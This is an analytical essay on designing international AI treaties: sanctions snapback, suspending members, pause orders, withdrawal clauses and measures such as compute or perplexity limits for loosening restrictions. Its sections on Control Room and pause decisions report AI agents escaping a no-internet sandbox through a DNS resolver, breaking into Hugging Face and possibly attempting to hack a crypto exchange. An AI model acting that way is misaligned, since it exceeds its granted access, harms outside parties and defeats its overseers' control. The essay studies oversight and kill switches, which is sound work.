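France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025. They offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and reopened talks with the United States, but the two sides did not reach an agreement. On 19 September the resolution to continue the relief needed nine votes and got four, from China, Russia, Pakistan and Algeria. It failed without a veto, with nine members against and two abstaining. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same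 margin, and the sanctions returned at the start of 28 September.

Iran, Russia and China rejected the result. They argued that the three European countries' notice had no legal effect because those countries had not kept their side of the deal and had skipped its procedure for settling disputes. In October, Iran, Russia and China wrote to the UN that resolution 2231 had expired, along with every restriction on Iran. The UN cannot search ships or freeze bank accounts itself, so it depends on member states to carry out its sanctions, and two of Iran's most important trading partners would not do so.

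The United States had run into a similar dispute in August 2020, when it tried to start the procedure two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the council's 15 members objected that it no longer counted as a participant, and the council's presidents took no action on its notice. The snapback rule thus removed the argument over whether to restore sanctions, but states could still dispute who was entitled to invoke it. An AI treaty could name the states that may give notice and specify whether a party that has broken the rules keeps that right.

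The Iranian procedure was also due to expire on 18 October 2025. The Europeans had to give notice by mid-September or lose the option, which probably made them act sooner. A permanent right would have let them wait for the talks over inspections, though Iran would have been less likely to accept a deal that left the threat in place forever.

Suppose an AI treaty raised its training limit from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, and the lower limit would return 30 days after a complaint unless the council voted to keep the higher one. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could perform about 10^25 operations in those 30 days, so a developer that heard of the complaint on the first day could finish a run at the higher limit before the lower one returned. Sanctions can still work when they are restored after a month, but restoring a lower training limit does nothing about a model that already exists. The complaint would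 therefore have to freeze any new run above the lower limit while the council deliberated. If the council consisted of the United States and China, either country could then block the other's new large runs for a month with a single complaint, so the treaty would also need to limit how often a party may complain.

### Taking away a member's rights

The OPCW first suspended a member's rights in 2021. A year earlier, its investigators had concluded that the Syrian air force used sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities behind the attacks, and Syria did not comply. On 21 April 2021, the conference of all member states suspended Syria's rights to vote, to stand for the executive council and to hold any office. The decision passed by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. It needed two-thirds of the votes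 cast, and neither Syria nor Russia could veto it.

Syria lost its vote in the OPCW but kept all its duties, including the duty to admit inspectors. Its government did not become more cooperative. It refused a visa to the lead expert of the OPCW team examining gaps in its declaration, and talks about the gaps stalled. Cooperation improved markedly only after President Assad's government fell in December 2024, and it is hard to credit the lost vote for that.

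A large contributor can respond to a suspension by withholding money the organisation needs. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly suspended the voting rights of its Russian delegation in April 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea. Russia stopped paying its contribution to the Council in 2017, leaving a large shortfall in the budget. The assembly restored the delegation's full rights in June 2019, while Russia still held Crimea. Suspension can also lead members to leave. The West African bloc ECOWAS suspended Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger after military coups, and all three left in January 2025.

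These are a few prominent cases, and organisations that quietly persuaded a member to comply would attract less attention. They still suggest that losing a vote is a weak penalty for a government that cares more about the forbidden activity than about its seat. It would be an odd penalty for the MIRI treaty, because if the United States lost its vote, China would run the agreement alone. The draft's article on disputes doesn't list loss of a vote among the responses to a violation, which include extra monitoring, sanctions and giving up AI hardware.

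Suspending a participant from joint development raises more practical difficulties. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, soon after the invasion of Ukraine. Russia was not a member, but its institutes had helped to build and run the experiments. CERN's council let the cooperation agreement run until it expired on 30 November 2024 rather than end it early. About 500 scientists at Russian institutes lost their access. CERN kept its separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international organisation at Dubna, near Moscow. Some critics saw this as a loophole.

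The slow exit gave CERN's experiments more than two and a half years to find other people and money for the Russian share of the work. A joint AI project such as MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" would instead have to cut off a suspended partner's access to the model weights within hours, even if the partner remained entitled to its share of the profits. If the partner hosted data centres, the project might lose some of its computing power at the same time.

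### When the members stop the body

The Arctic Council coordinates research and environmental protection in the far north. On 3 March 2022, seven of its eight members stopped attending its meetings because the eighth, Russia, had invaded Ukraine. Russia held the chair at the time. The council has no founding treaty, so the seven did not need a legal ground or a vote. In June 2022 they restarted projects that did not involve Russia. After Norway took over the chair in May 2023, all eight members gradually resumed technical work, at first in writing and later in online meetings.

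The pause did limited damage because most Arctic research could wait or continue through national institutes. A joint body that assesses AI research could probably survive a similar interruption. An AI inspectorate could not, because its cameras, records and spot checks would have to continue through any quarrel between members, which would require fallback arrangements. It would be safer to let governments suspend their attendance at political meetings but not inspectors' access.

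### Pause orders in AI agreements

The MIRI draft treaty allows the work itself to be halted. Its technical body can pause one approved training run or a whole class of runs. A party that discovers a run above the permitted size must report and halt it, and the run can resume only with the technical body's approval.

The order to pause lasts until the technical body considers it safe to continue. The draft by Scher and colleagues does not define what counts as a worrying ability, set a date for reviewing the order or list what a developer must show before it may resume. Strangely, the draft requires a government that sabotages or bombs a data centre to state publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop, but requires nothing similar of the technical body when it pauses a run.

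The technical body also decides whether a paused run can resume, and each member of the executive council can veto that decision. If the body paused a French company's run and later found it safe, the United States or China could apparently still keep it paused permanently, and France, which has no seat on the initial council, could not overrule them. The draft handles emergency changes to the training limits better, because they lapse after 30 days unless the council approves them. A similar deadline for pause orders would force a decision, but it would let a dangerous run restart if the council were deadlocked. Requiring a majority vote to resume would be safer, although neither the United States nor China is likely to accept that for its own runs.

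Other proposals give the same power to different bodies. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose that an international network of AI safety institutes audit models above a compute threshold, along with their developers' security and management. The network could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable, which would put the decision close to the people who run the tests. But the existing institutes belong to governments, and an American company might suspect the motives of a foreign institute that ordered it to stop.

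Finke describes a more forceful idea from earlier papers, in which states hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure. Any of them could halt development elsewhere by withholding its key, without an inspection or a council vote. But a government could also prolong a pause by doing nothing, whether it had evidence of danger or just wanted to slow a competitor. Finke doesn't assume such keys will exist, and expects states without them to comply mainly to protect their reputations.

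### Stopping a job in 35 seconds

On 9 November 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, a system for halting jobs on its research computers. Raj (2026) explains how it works in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Each research job receives an identity number, which it sends to the software that runs a model whenever it needs output from that model. The software then checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission. If a researcher or a monitoring system has ordered a stop, Control Room refuses, and the model produces nothing more for that job.

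A cancelled permission can keep working for up to 35 seconds, because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking every request with Control Room. OpenAI is trying to reduce this delay to zero. If Control Room breaks down, the software refuses all requests until Control Room recovers, a design called fail-closed. At the launch, this rule already covered research on frontier models and was due to cover the rest within days, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

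CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the research program may keep running after the order, but without any further output from the model, so the halt works even if the program does not stop. The article also notes that OpenAI has not released independent test results, or figures on how often it has used the system and how many of those alarms were false.

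Control Room would not be enough to carry out a treaty's pause order. The supervised company owns the switch and could presumably change the software. The system also acts on requests for model output. Training depends on such requests when a model learns by attempting tasks, but the first stage of training consists mostly of calculations on existing text, so the switch would probably not stop it. A treaty body would probably need a second switch that cuts the power to the chips or the connections between them, using equipment that the company cannot alter unnoticed.

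### Deciding to stop, and when to start again

OpenAI built Control Room after an incident in which the decision took much longer than 35 seconds. On 20 September 2026, an AI agent that should have had no internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, a service that translates website names into numerical addresses. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes the company's admission that this caused "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

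Since August, OpenAI had expected its teams to pause if they could not rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. The September run went on for about five times that long. Control Room would have shortened the last step, but someone or something would still have had to give the order.

The next table shows how much computing 100,000 H100s could do during delays of different lengths, assuming they run at 40% of their peak speed. It compares each amount with 10^24 FLOP, the threshold above which the MIRI treaty bans runs.

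| Delay | Training compute | Share of the banned amount |
|---|---|---|
| **35 seconds**, Control Room's maximum | 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP | 0.14% |
| **30 minutes**, OpenAI's rule for ruling out a problem | 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP | 7% |
| **2.5 hours**, the September shutdown | 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 36% |
| **6 days**, the MIRI treaty's time for an explanation and access | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 21 times |
| **3 months**, normal notice under Article 65 | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 311 times |

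Reducing 35 seconds to zero would therefore save very little time. Authorizing an inspector to order a temporary halt before the accused government has explained itself would save much more, but it would also produce more unjustified halts, since most alarms can be false when violations are rare. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour for each chip, an idle cluster of 100,000 H100s costs $4.8 million a day. That is tolerable for a day while inspectors look into an alarm, but a developer would fight hard against a pause of several months.

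People can also disagree about whether written conditions for stopping have been met. OpenAI has a voluntary policy to "halt further development" if a model reaches a critical level of risk before suitable safeguards are specified. One sign of this level is that a model, given only a general goal, can devise and carry out a new kind of cyberattack on a well-defended target. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) that some safety experts thought this might have met OpenAI's description of a critical risk. If outside experts and a developer can disagree about the developer's own wording, rival governments will probably disagree about which capabilities are "worrisome".

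OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and improved its security before restarting. The September escape happened about six weeks after that pause ended. The company then paused work on its most capable models again. According to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026), it promised to resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and after further red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break the system). Training restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, with the models cut off from the internet.

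Those conditions were more specific than anything in the MIRI draft, but the company that wanted to restart judged whether it had met them. Kahn notes that Transluce, an outside research firm, had found signs of a possible further incident on 19 and 20 September, in which an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange. Under a treaty, someone would have to decide whether such a report justified extending the pause. The United States would be judging evidence about a Chinese developer, or China about an American one, and each month of delay could benefit the judging country's own companies.

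A condition that the model be "safe" would be very hard to meet, because current tests cannot certify safety. Scholefield and colleagues contrast two views on the burden of proof. Luca Righetti looks for tests so convincing that policymakers would accept a pause based on the result, which makes a pause hard to start. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead require developers to produce positive evidence of safety, so a pause would be hard to end.

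A treaty could set a low standard of proof for a short pause and a higher one for a long pause. An inspector's reasonable suspicion might justify a 72-hour pause, while a longer one would need evidence from a second, independent check. The order would name the suspected fault and the repair or test that would end the pause, such as closing a network connection and letting inspectors try to get through it. Inspectors can check such a repair within days. If the concern is the model's own abilities, there may be no such repair, and the governments would have to decide whether to let the training run continue.

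## Withdrawal, expiry and the gradual lifting of limits

A pause order stops particular training runs while the treaty behind it stays in force. The limits can end permanently if a government withdraws, if the treaty expires for everyone, or if the parties raise the limits in steps until they no longer restrict anything. Governments have long experience with withdrawal and expiry, but very little with treaties that loosen as a technology becomes safer.

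### What treaty law says about leaving

Article 54 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* allows parties to end or leave a treaty only if its text provides for it or all the parties consent. In an AI treaty with 40 members and no clause on ending it, one government that benefited from the limits could keep the other 39 formally bound by refusing consent. Under Article 55, a treaty normally stays in force even if fewer parties remain than it needed to start, so a limit on training could still legally bind the remaining members after both the United States and China had left.

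In August 1997, North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Secretary-General replied that it could not do so without every other party's consent. A government that wanted to leave an AI treaty with no exit clause would probably get a similar answer. Arms control treaties nearly always have an exit clause, so the other parties could argue that the negotiators had left one out on purpose.

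Article 62, on a fundamental change of circumstances, gives little help. The change must be unforeseen and must radically transform the duties the parties still have to perform, and the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent. A state cannot rely on a change that its own breach caused. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected a claim of changed circumstances by Hungary, which had abandoned a Danube dam project agreed with Czechoslovakia. Hungary pointed, among other things, to new knowledge about environmental damage, but the judges thought the parties could have foreseen that such knowledge would grow. A government that wanted to leave an AI treaty because algorithms had improved or models had become safer would face the same objection.

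Leaving frees a state only from future duties, and under Article 70 it remains responsible for breaches it committed as a member. Article 68 lets a state take back its notice of withdrawal at any time before it takes effect.

### The usual exit clauses

Since the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, most arms control treaties have used almost the same withdrawal clause, which lets a party leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. Because each state judges this for itself, the clause restrains it mainly through the notice period and the embarrassment of giving a weak explanation.

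| Agreement | Duration | Notice | Must the leaver give reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Washington Naval Treaty**, 1922 | To the end of 1936, then open-ended | 2 years | No |
| **Non-Proliferation Treaty**, 1968 | 25 years, made indefinite in 1995 | 3 months | Yes |
| **Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty**, 1972 | Unlimited | 6 months | Yes |
| **Chemical Weapons Convention**, 1993 | Unlimited | 90 days | Yes |
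| **Paris Agreement**, 2015 | Unlimited | 1 year, after the first 3 years | No |
| **MIRI draft**, 2025 | Unlimited | 12 months | Not expressly |
| **Finke's proposal**, 2026 | 5 years, perhaps 2 more | 4 months | Yes |

A state withdrawing from the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons must give 12 months' notice and, unusually, if it is in an armed conflict when the year ends, it stays bound until the conflict is over. A similar rule in an AI agreement would stop a government from legally leaving during a war, when it would be most tempted to train AI without limits. However, no country with nuclear weapons has joined the nuclear treaty.

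Finke examined eight sets of agreements, including most of those in the table, and found that none specifies an achievement that would end it. Their clauses mainly cover states that want to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

### North Korea, the United States and Japan

North Korea announced on 12 March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, after the IAEA demanded access to two suspected nuclear waste sites. Article X of the treaty requires three months' notice (Finke incorrectly gives six). North Korea suspended its notice on 11 June, a day before it would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003 it revived the notice and claimed that its withdrawal would be complete the next day, since only one day of the original period remained.

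The Vienna Convention allows a state to revoke a notice of withdrawal but does not mention suspending one and resuming it ten years later. Many governments therefore thought that North Korea needed to give a new three months' notice, and the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have never agreed on whether it left. At a meeting in spring 2003 the chairman kept North Korea's nameplate himself, so the members did not have to decide whether to display it.

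The legal dispute made little practical difference, because a new notice would have run out in April 2003 anyway. The inspectors had left on 31 December 2002, before the withdrawal. The Security Council discussed the matter in April 2003 without acting, and imposed sanctions only after North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006. One sentence in an AI treaty could bar states from resuming a suspended notice period. It would be harder to make a departing state keep admitting inspectors during the notice period, when the other parties would most want to see its data centres.

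The United States followed the text of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty exactly when it withdrew. The treaty, originally with the Soviet Union, restricted defences against long-range missiles to keep each country vulnerable to the other's retaliation. President Bush gave Russia notice on 13 December 2001, and the treaty ended six months later. He did not accuse Russia of cheating. According to Finke, the public explanation was that the treaty hindered defences against terrorists and "rogue" states. The extraordinary events were thus mainly the actions of terrorists and states outside the treaty. An AI treaty with the same clause would let a member leave because of a project in a country that had never joined.

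President Putin called the decision a mistake but said that it did not threaten Russia. The day after the treaty ended, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, which would have removed multiple warheads from land-based missiles but had never taken effect. In 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as a response to the American withdrawal. The United States began building missile silos in Alaska within days of the treaty's end but installed the first interceptors only in 2004. By contrast, a country that left an AI treaty with its data centres intact could start a previously prohibited training run as soon as its withdrawal took effect.

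Japan ended the Washington Naval Treaty for all five of its parties, as Article XXIII allowed any one of them to do. The treaty limited their battleships and allowed Japan three tons for every five that Britain or the United States could have. No party could end it before 31 December 1936, almost 15 years after the signing, and a party that wanted it to end then had to give two years' notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, which also obliged the five powers to hold a conference within a year. They met in London in December 1935, and Japan walked out the following month when the others refused it an equal fleet.

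Japanese designers had started work on the battleship Yamato in 1934, while the treaty still applied. The shipyard laid the keel in November 1937, and the finished ship was nearly twice the treaty's limit of 35,000 tons. Because the limit on building did not prevent design work, the Japanese navy could prepare for an expiry date it knew in advance. AI developers could do the same by writing code, collecting data and ordering equipment before a limit expired. The two years' notice did at least give the other navies time to plan their own ships, since a battleship took several years to build.

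### Seven ways to decide when limits may loosen

Finke asks how a treaty could end because it had succeeded. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap training compute, and that some states outside the agreement have weaker but real AI capabilities. The parties raise the cap when they meet a relaxation condition, and a large enough increase would amount to ending the agreement.

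Finke judges each possible condition by four criteria. A condition is accurate if it is met only when the danger has really fallen, even if companies or governments try to manipulate it. It is verifiable if everyone can tell whether it has been met. It preserves sovereignty if it leaves governments a plausible way out when their own view of the risk changes, and it has precedent if earlier treaties have used something like it successfully. Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order depends on his assumption that governments would fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

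| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No condition at all** | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| **Fixed time limit** | Low | High | Medium | High |
| **Withdrawal for extraordinary events** | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| **No AI-related incidents** | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| **A global AI project exists** | Medium | High | Low | Low |
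| **Progress in preparedness** | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| **A later body writes the condition** | Depends on the text | Depends on the text | High | Medium |

These are one researcher's judgements, and they are not entirely consistent. Finke rates the precedent for having no condition as low in his discussion but medium in his table. As a rough comparison, if low counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, and the four criteria have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in his order, progress in preparedness scores 23 out of 30. The absence of incidents scores 21, and no other condition with a full set of grades scores more than 19.

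The high score for an absence of incidents is questionable. Somebody who wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause an incident, and of the 370 AI-related incidents recorded in one database for 2025, 211 were attributed to malicious actors. Finke is also right that a year without incidents while models are restricted would be weak evidence that much stronger models are safe.

Preparedness covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with effects of AI such as cyberattacks or sudden unemployment. It is hard to decide who should judge it. A council of experts could estimate the probability of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the limits, but governments might weigh the risks differently and reject the estimate. Finke therefore considers asking the council about narrower achievements, such as mathematical proofs that a system meets safety requirements,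 or a full account of the concepts a model uses to produce its output.

A treaty could also raise its limit once developers have a system that attackers cannot trick into giving harmful answers. In one trial that Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours on a protected model, and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened a challenge to the public, several people found methods that worked on all ten within five days. If a treaty had accepted the first result as meeting its condition, it would have raised the limit just before the public broke the system.

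A global AI project would let its members slow down together, but it would not make AI safe by itself. Any country whose participation is essential would also have a veto, because it could keep the limits in force by refusing to join.

Finke prefers to set up a body that will later write the condition for lifting the restrictions. His model is the protection of the ozone layer, where the Vienna Convention of 1985 committed states mainly to research and cooperation, and the Montreal Protocol added binding cuts two years later. Because AI develops much faster than ozone loss, he would reverse the order, so that the restrictions apply from the first day and the parties decide afterwards what would justify lifting them.

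His recommended agreement lasts five years. During that time, a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing the limits, which must deal with catastrophic misuse, catastrophic effects on society and AI that escapes human control. The parties themselves must accept the conditions. If they cannot agree by the end of the fifth year, they may extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A party may leave earlier because of extraordinary events if it gives four months' notice.

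### Where the four months come from

Finke proposes a notice period of four months, based on construction times for data centres. In his scenario, a country outside the treaty that was previously far behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and begins to build a data centre for them. The members want to be free to train larger models before it is ready. The fastest completed frontier facility took only around four months to build, although developers planned to take 12 months for the quickest gigawatt-sized data centre. A four-month notice period would be fairly short, at the 28th percentile among 86 international agreements in an earlier study.

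The calculation assumes that the members detect the construction at once and give notice the same day. If they took a month to find the site and another to decide, the outsider would finish building two months before their notice period ended. It would then have to train its model. A gigawatt could power perhaps 700,000 H100s and their cooling, and at 40% of peak speed the chips would perform 10^27 FLOP in about six weeks. The outsider could therefore finish its model before the members could legally start training a larger one.

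The right notice period also depends on the limit. Finke has in mind a limit that only a whole frontier data centre could reach. At the MIRI treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, an outsider could finish a run in the same six weeks with only about 700 H100s, which would fit in an existing building. A four-month notice period would then be far too long for a member that wanted to stay ahead. Finke accepts that construction may get faster, especially for smaller sites, and that good monitoring of chips could give members earlier warning.

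A short notice period is dangerous for the parties that stay, because a departing country could spend those four months building its own data centre and switch it on as its obligations ended. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. He points to the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, which no party could leave during its first 14 years.

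### If the parties agree on nothing

Finke's plan requires agreement both to adopt the conditions and to extend the treaty. If the parties agree on neither, the limits apparently end after five years. A government that wanted this result could reject every proposed condition as too strict or too vague, refuse the extension and wait, without having to persuade anyone or withdraw. It might be the leader, expecting to win a race, or a follower that had quietly prepared for one.

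Finke suggests that the treaty could name a smaller group of states whose agreement is enough. This would prevent a minor member from blocking agreement. But the group would surely include the United States and China, and either could still let the limits lapse.

If the limits instead stayed until all parties agreed to raise them, a government with weak AI companies could hold back everyone else indefinitely. Keeping limits too long still seems less dangerous than lifting them too early, because the parties can raise a limit later but cannot take back a model that somebody has trained and copied. A government that lost patience could still use the withdrawal clause, provided it gave public notice and an explanation.

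The Non-Proliferation Treaty required a conference after 25 years to decide, by majority, whether the treaty would continue indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The conference could not choose to end it. In May 1995 the members made it permanent without a formal vote. An AI treaty could similarly let a majority choose between keeping the present limit for two more years and raising it by a set amount, so that blocking a decision would no longer abolish the limit.

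Small automatic increases would avoid a sudden jump. If the limit started at 10^24 FLOP and tripled every year, it would take more than six years to reach 10^27. The limit would in effect loosen faster if algorithms kept improving. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite, a model that originally needed 243 times the permitted computation would fit within the limit after five years, even if the limit never changed.

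### The MIRI treaty's barriers to leaving

The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues has unlimited duration under Article XV. According to Finke, they name conditions for ending the halt, such as an established consensus on how to align superintelligent AI, strong controls on misuse and a global project under joint monitoring. But the draft's articles on revision and duration do not require anyone to raise a limit when these conditions are met.

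Article XIV lets every party recommend amendments, but the executive council may ignore them. The council's own amendments take effect as soon as all its members agree, and its only initial members are the United States and China. The Vienna Convention permits this rule, although by default an amendment binds only the states that accept it. A country like France could be bound by new restrictions it had opposed, and its only legal remedy would be to withdraw.

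A state that left would lose nearly all its AI hardware. The draft uses the familiar clause on extraordinary events and requires 12 months' notice. During that year, the departing state must help the other members certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI. It must transfer every cluster larger than 16 H100s, and its equipment for making advanced chips, to a place the council approves, or make them permanently unusable. Members may run existing models on monitored chips, so a state that followed the withdrawal rules would have less AI than one that stayed.

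The paper acknowledges that these terms go beyond what its authors could readily find in earlier treaties. They might be effective against a small country that depends on foreign chips. But it is very hard to believe that the United States would ship its data centres abroad under Chinese supervision after deciding to withdraw, or that China would ship its own under American supervision.

The draft also exposes a former member to the same "protective actions" as any other non-member, up to and including military strikes. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty cannot impose duties on a state outside it without that state's consent. The draft therefore relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but that right applies to an armed attack, and many governments would not count a training run as one.

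Its precedent is the 2006 sanctions on North Korea. They were binding because the Security Council ordered them under the UN Charter, which North Korea had not left, but North Korea kept its weapons. The council could not do the same to the United States or China, since each has a veto.

Scher and colleagues suggest technical barriers as alternatives. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let each country permanently disable the other's chips, or new chips could stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licences. States could also put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew. These methods would make leaving less attractive, but they would also give foreign governments power over computers that hospitals, banks and armies might use every day.

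### Perplexity as a measure for lifting limits

To raise limits gradually, the parties need a measure of AI progress. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, proposes one, along with limits that developers promise not to cross until they can better understand and monitor their models. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders want such limits to rise as confidence in safety measures grows and human abilities improve. These limits are voluntary and apply to companies, but a treaty could use the same measure.

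Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its score depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

log-perplexity = − average of ln(probability of the actual next token)

A lower score, which developers also call the loss, is better. They measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. OpenAI gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the models gave the correct token a typical probability of 37%, 40% and 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 50%, but does not know what they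 will be.

Better pretraining methods let developers reach the same loss with fewer operations, which weakens a limit on training compute but not a limit on loss. Inspectors could also monitor the loss during training and stop the run at the agreed value.

The main weakness is that models improve a great deal after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing his own company's figures and pointing out that loss does not depend on this second stage. Comparisons that he made with a general capability index, which IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports, show how misleading a limit on loss could be:

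| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | about 0.904 | 127 |
| **o1** | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| **o3** | 0.902 | 149 |
| **GPT-4.5** | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have prohibited GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. The blogger thezvi similarly points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining figures changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved enormously.

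Pachocki concedes this problem and names three others. Developers use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. And nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some text is impossible to predict. Near that minimum, a tiny improvement could mean a large gain in intelligence, so each equal step in a treaty's limit would be more dangerous than the last.

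IT之家 also reports that Kaplan worries a limit on loss would be easy to manipulate and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase points instead of doing what its developers want, so the limit might encourage a riskier kind of training. Pachocki measured his figures on OpenAI's internal code. If a treaty used a similar measure, a developer could presumably get a worse score by leaving some code out of pretraining and teaching it later.

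InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot check OpenAI's published values. An inspectorate could solve part of this problem by testing every model on the same secret, newly written text. It would need to calculate the score per character, since companies divide text into tokens differently, and replace the text regularly, because a model trained on a leaked copy would score far too well.

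Compute has also become a less useful measure. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to figures Kaplan disclosed to explain his position. The limit of 10^27 FLOP in the plan for an "Intelsat for AGI" would not have stopped any of those. Kaplan would prefer to combine benchmarks of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a record of how much AI speeds up research. He also wants outside auditors inside the companies, and a delay before developers use a new frontier model to build its successor.

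Even with an ideal measure of capability, the parties would still need a reason to raise the limit. Pachocki's example of such a reason is a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes down before it answers. Kaplan accepts that stronger models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, but thinks monitors that improve along with them could still catch specific misconduct, such as an escape from a test environment. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki has not set a first limit or a date. A treaty would need both, as well as someone other than the developers to test the new monitors, for example by hiding known misconduct in a model's work and counting how much of it the monitors find.

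## Whether an easy exit strengthens or weakens an agreement

The MIRI draft would take nearly all the AI hardware of a state that leaves, because its authors want a treaty that members cannot easily abandon. Research on treaty design suggests that this could backfire, because states may be more willing to join an agreement, and to promise more in it, if they have a reasonable way out. But most of that research concerns trade and the environment, where a government that breaks an agreement can usually do only limited damage before the others respond. With frontier AI, the others may not be able to respond before the damage is serious.

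### The case for a way out

A government that signs a treaty cannot know how burdensome its promises will be in ten years. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos thinks this uncertainty can stop states from committing at all, and that a fixed term can protect them against it. Her model in *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005) predicts that governments will choose a fixed term more often when the future is less certain and they dislike risk more, and less often when a fixed term has greater drawbacks. A random sample of agreements strongly supported these predictions.

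An end date also gives the parties a chance to learn. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) describes states that do not know at first how an agreement will divide its gains, find out from experience, and then renegotiate. This works less well when the parties' fortunes change a lot for reasons unrelated to the agreement. The paper's main example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which had an original term of 25 years.

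It would often be hard to tell which outcomes an AI treaty had caused. If Chinese models fell behind during its first two years, the cause might be the treaty's limit on training, a shortage of chips or one company's bad decisions. If the treaty had a short term, governments could therefore have to renegotiate it before they had learned much about its effects.

A withdrawal clause is another form of insurance. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, argues that easy exit encourages more states to ratify, and may let them negotiate deeper commitments, because they can leave if the agreement turns out badly. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, argue that the longer states expect an agreement to last, the harder they bargain over its terms, which can delay or prevent agreement. The initial terms matter less if a state can later depart from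 the rules for a while.

An easy exit can attract more signatures, but it is doubtful that more signatures lead to deeper commitments. The clause that reassures a government before it signs also lets its partners leave when the treaty becomes inconvenient. Helfer points out that states which expect this will invest less in the agreement. A government would be unlikely to dismantle a chip factory if its rival could leave within months. In some economic models, deeper cooperation makes exit more likely, and the possibility of exit lowers the best initial level of cooperation.

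In ordinary treaties, a hard exit also discourages states that are not serious from joining. An AI treaty could not screen out the United States or China this way, because it needs both of them whether they are serious or not.

### What an escape should cost

An escape clause lets a state temporarily stop following a rule without breaking or leaving the treaty. Almost all trade agreements have one. Rosendorff and Milner use a model of two trading countries to explain why using such a clause should carry a cost.

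Each government gains most if it protects its own industries while the other keeps its market open, but both do better when both cooperate than when both protect. Every year an unexpected shock, such as a surge of imports, changes how much a government would gain by breaking the rules. Suppose first that there is no escape clause and a single breach ends cooperation for good. The agreement is then safe only if

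largest possible gain from a breach < [d / (1 − d)] × (P − N)

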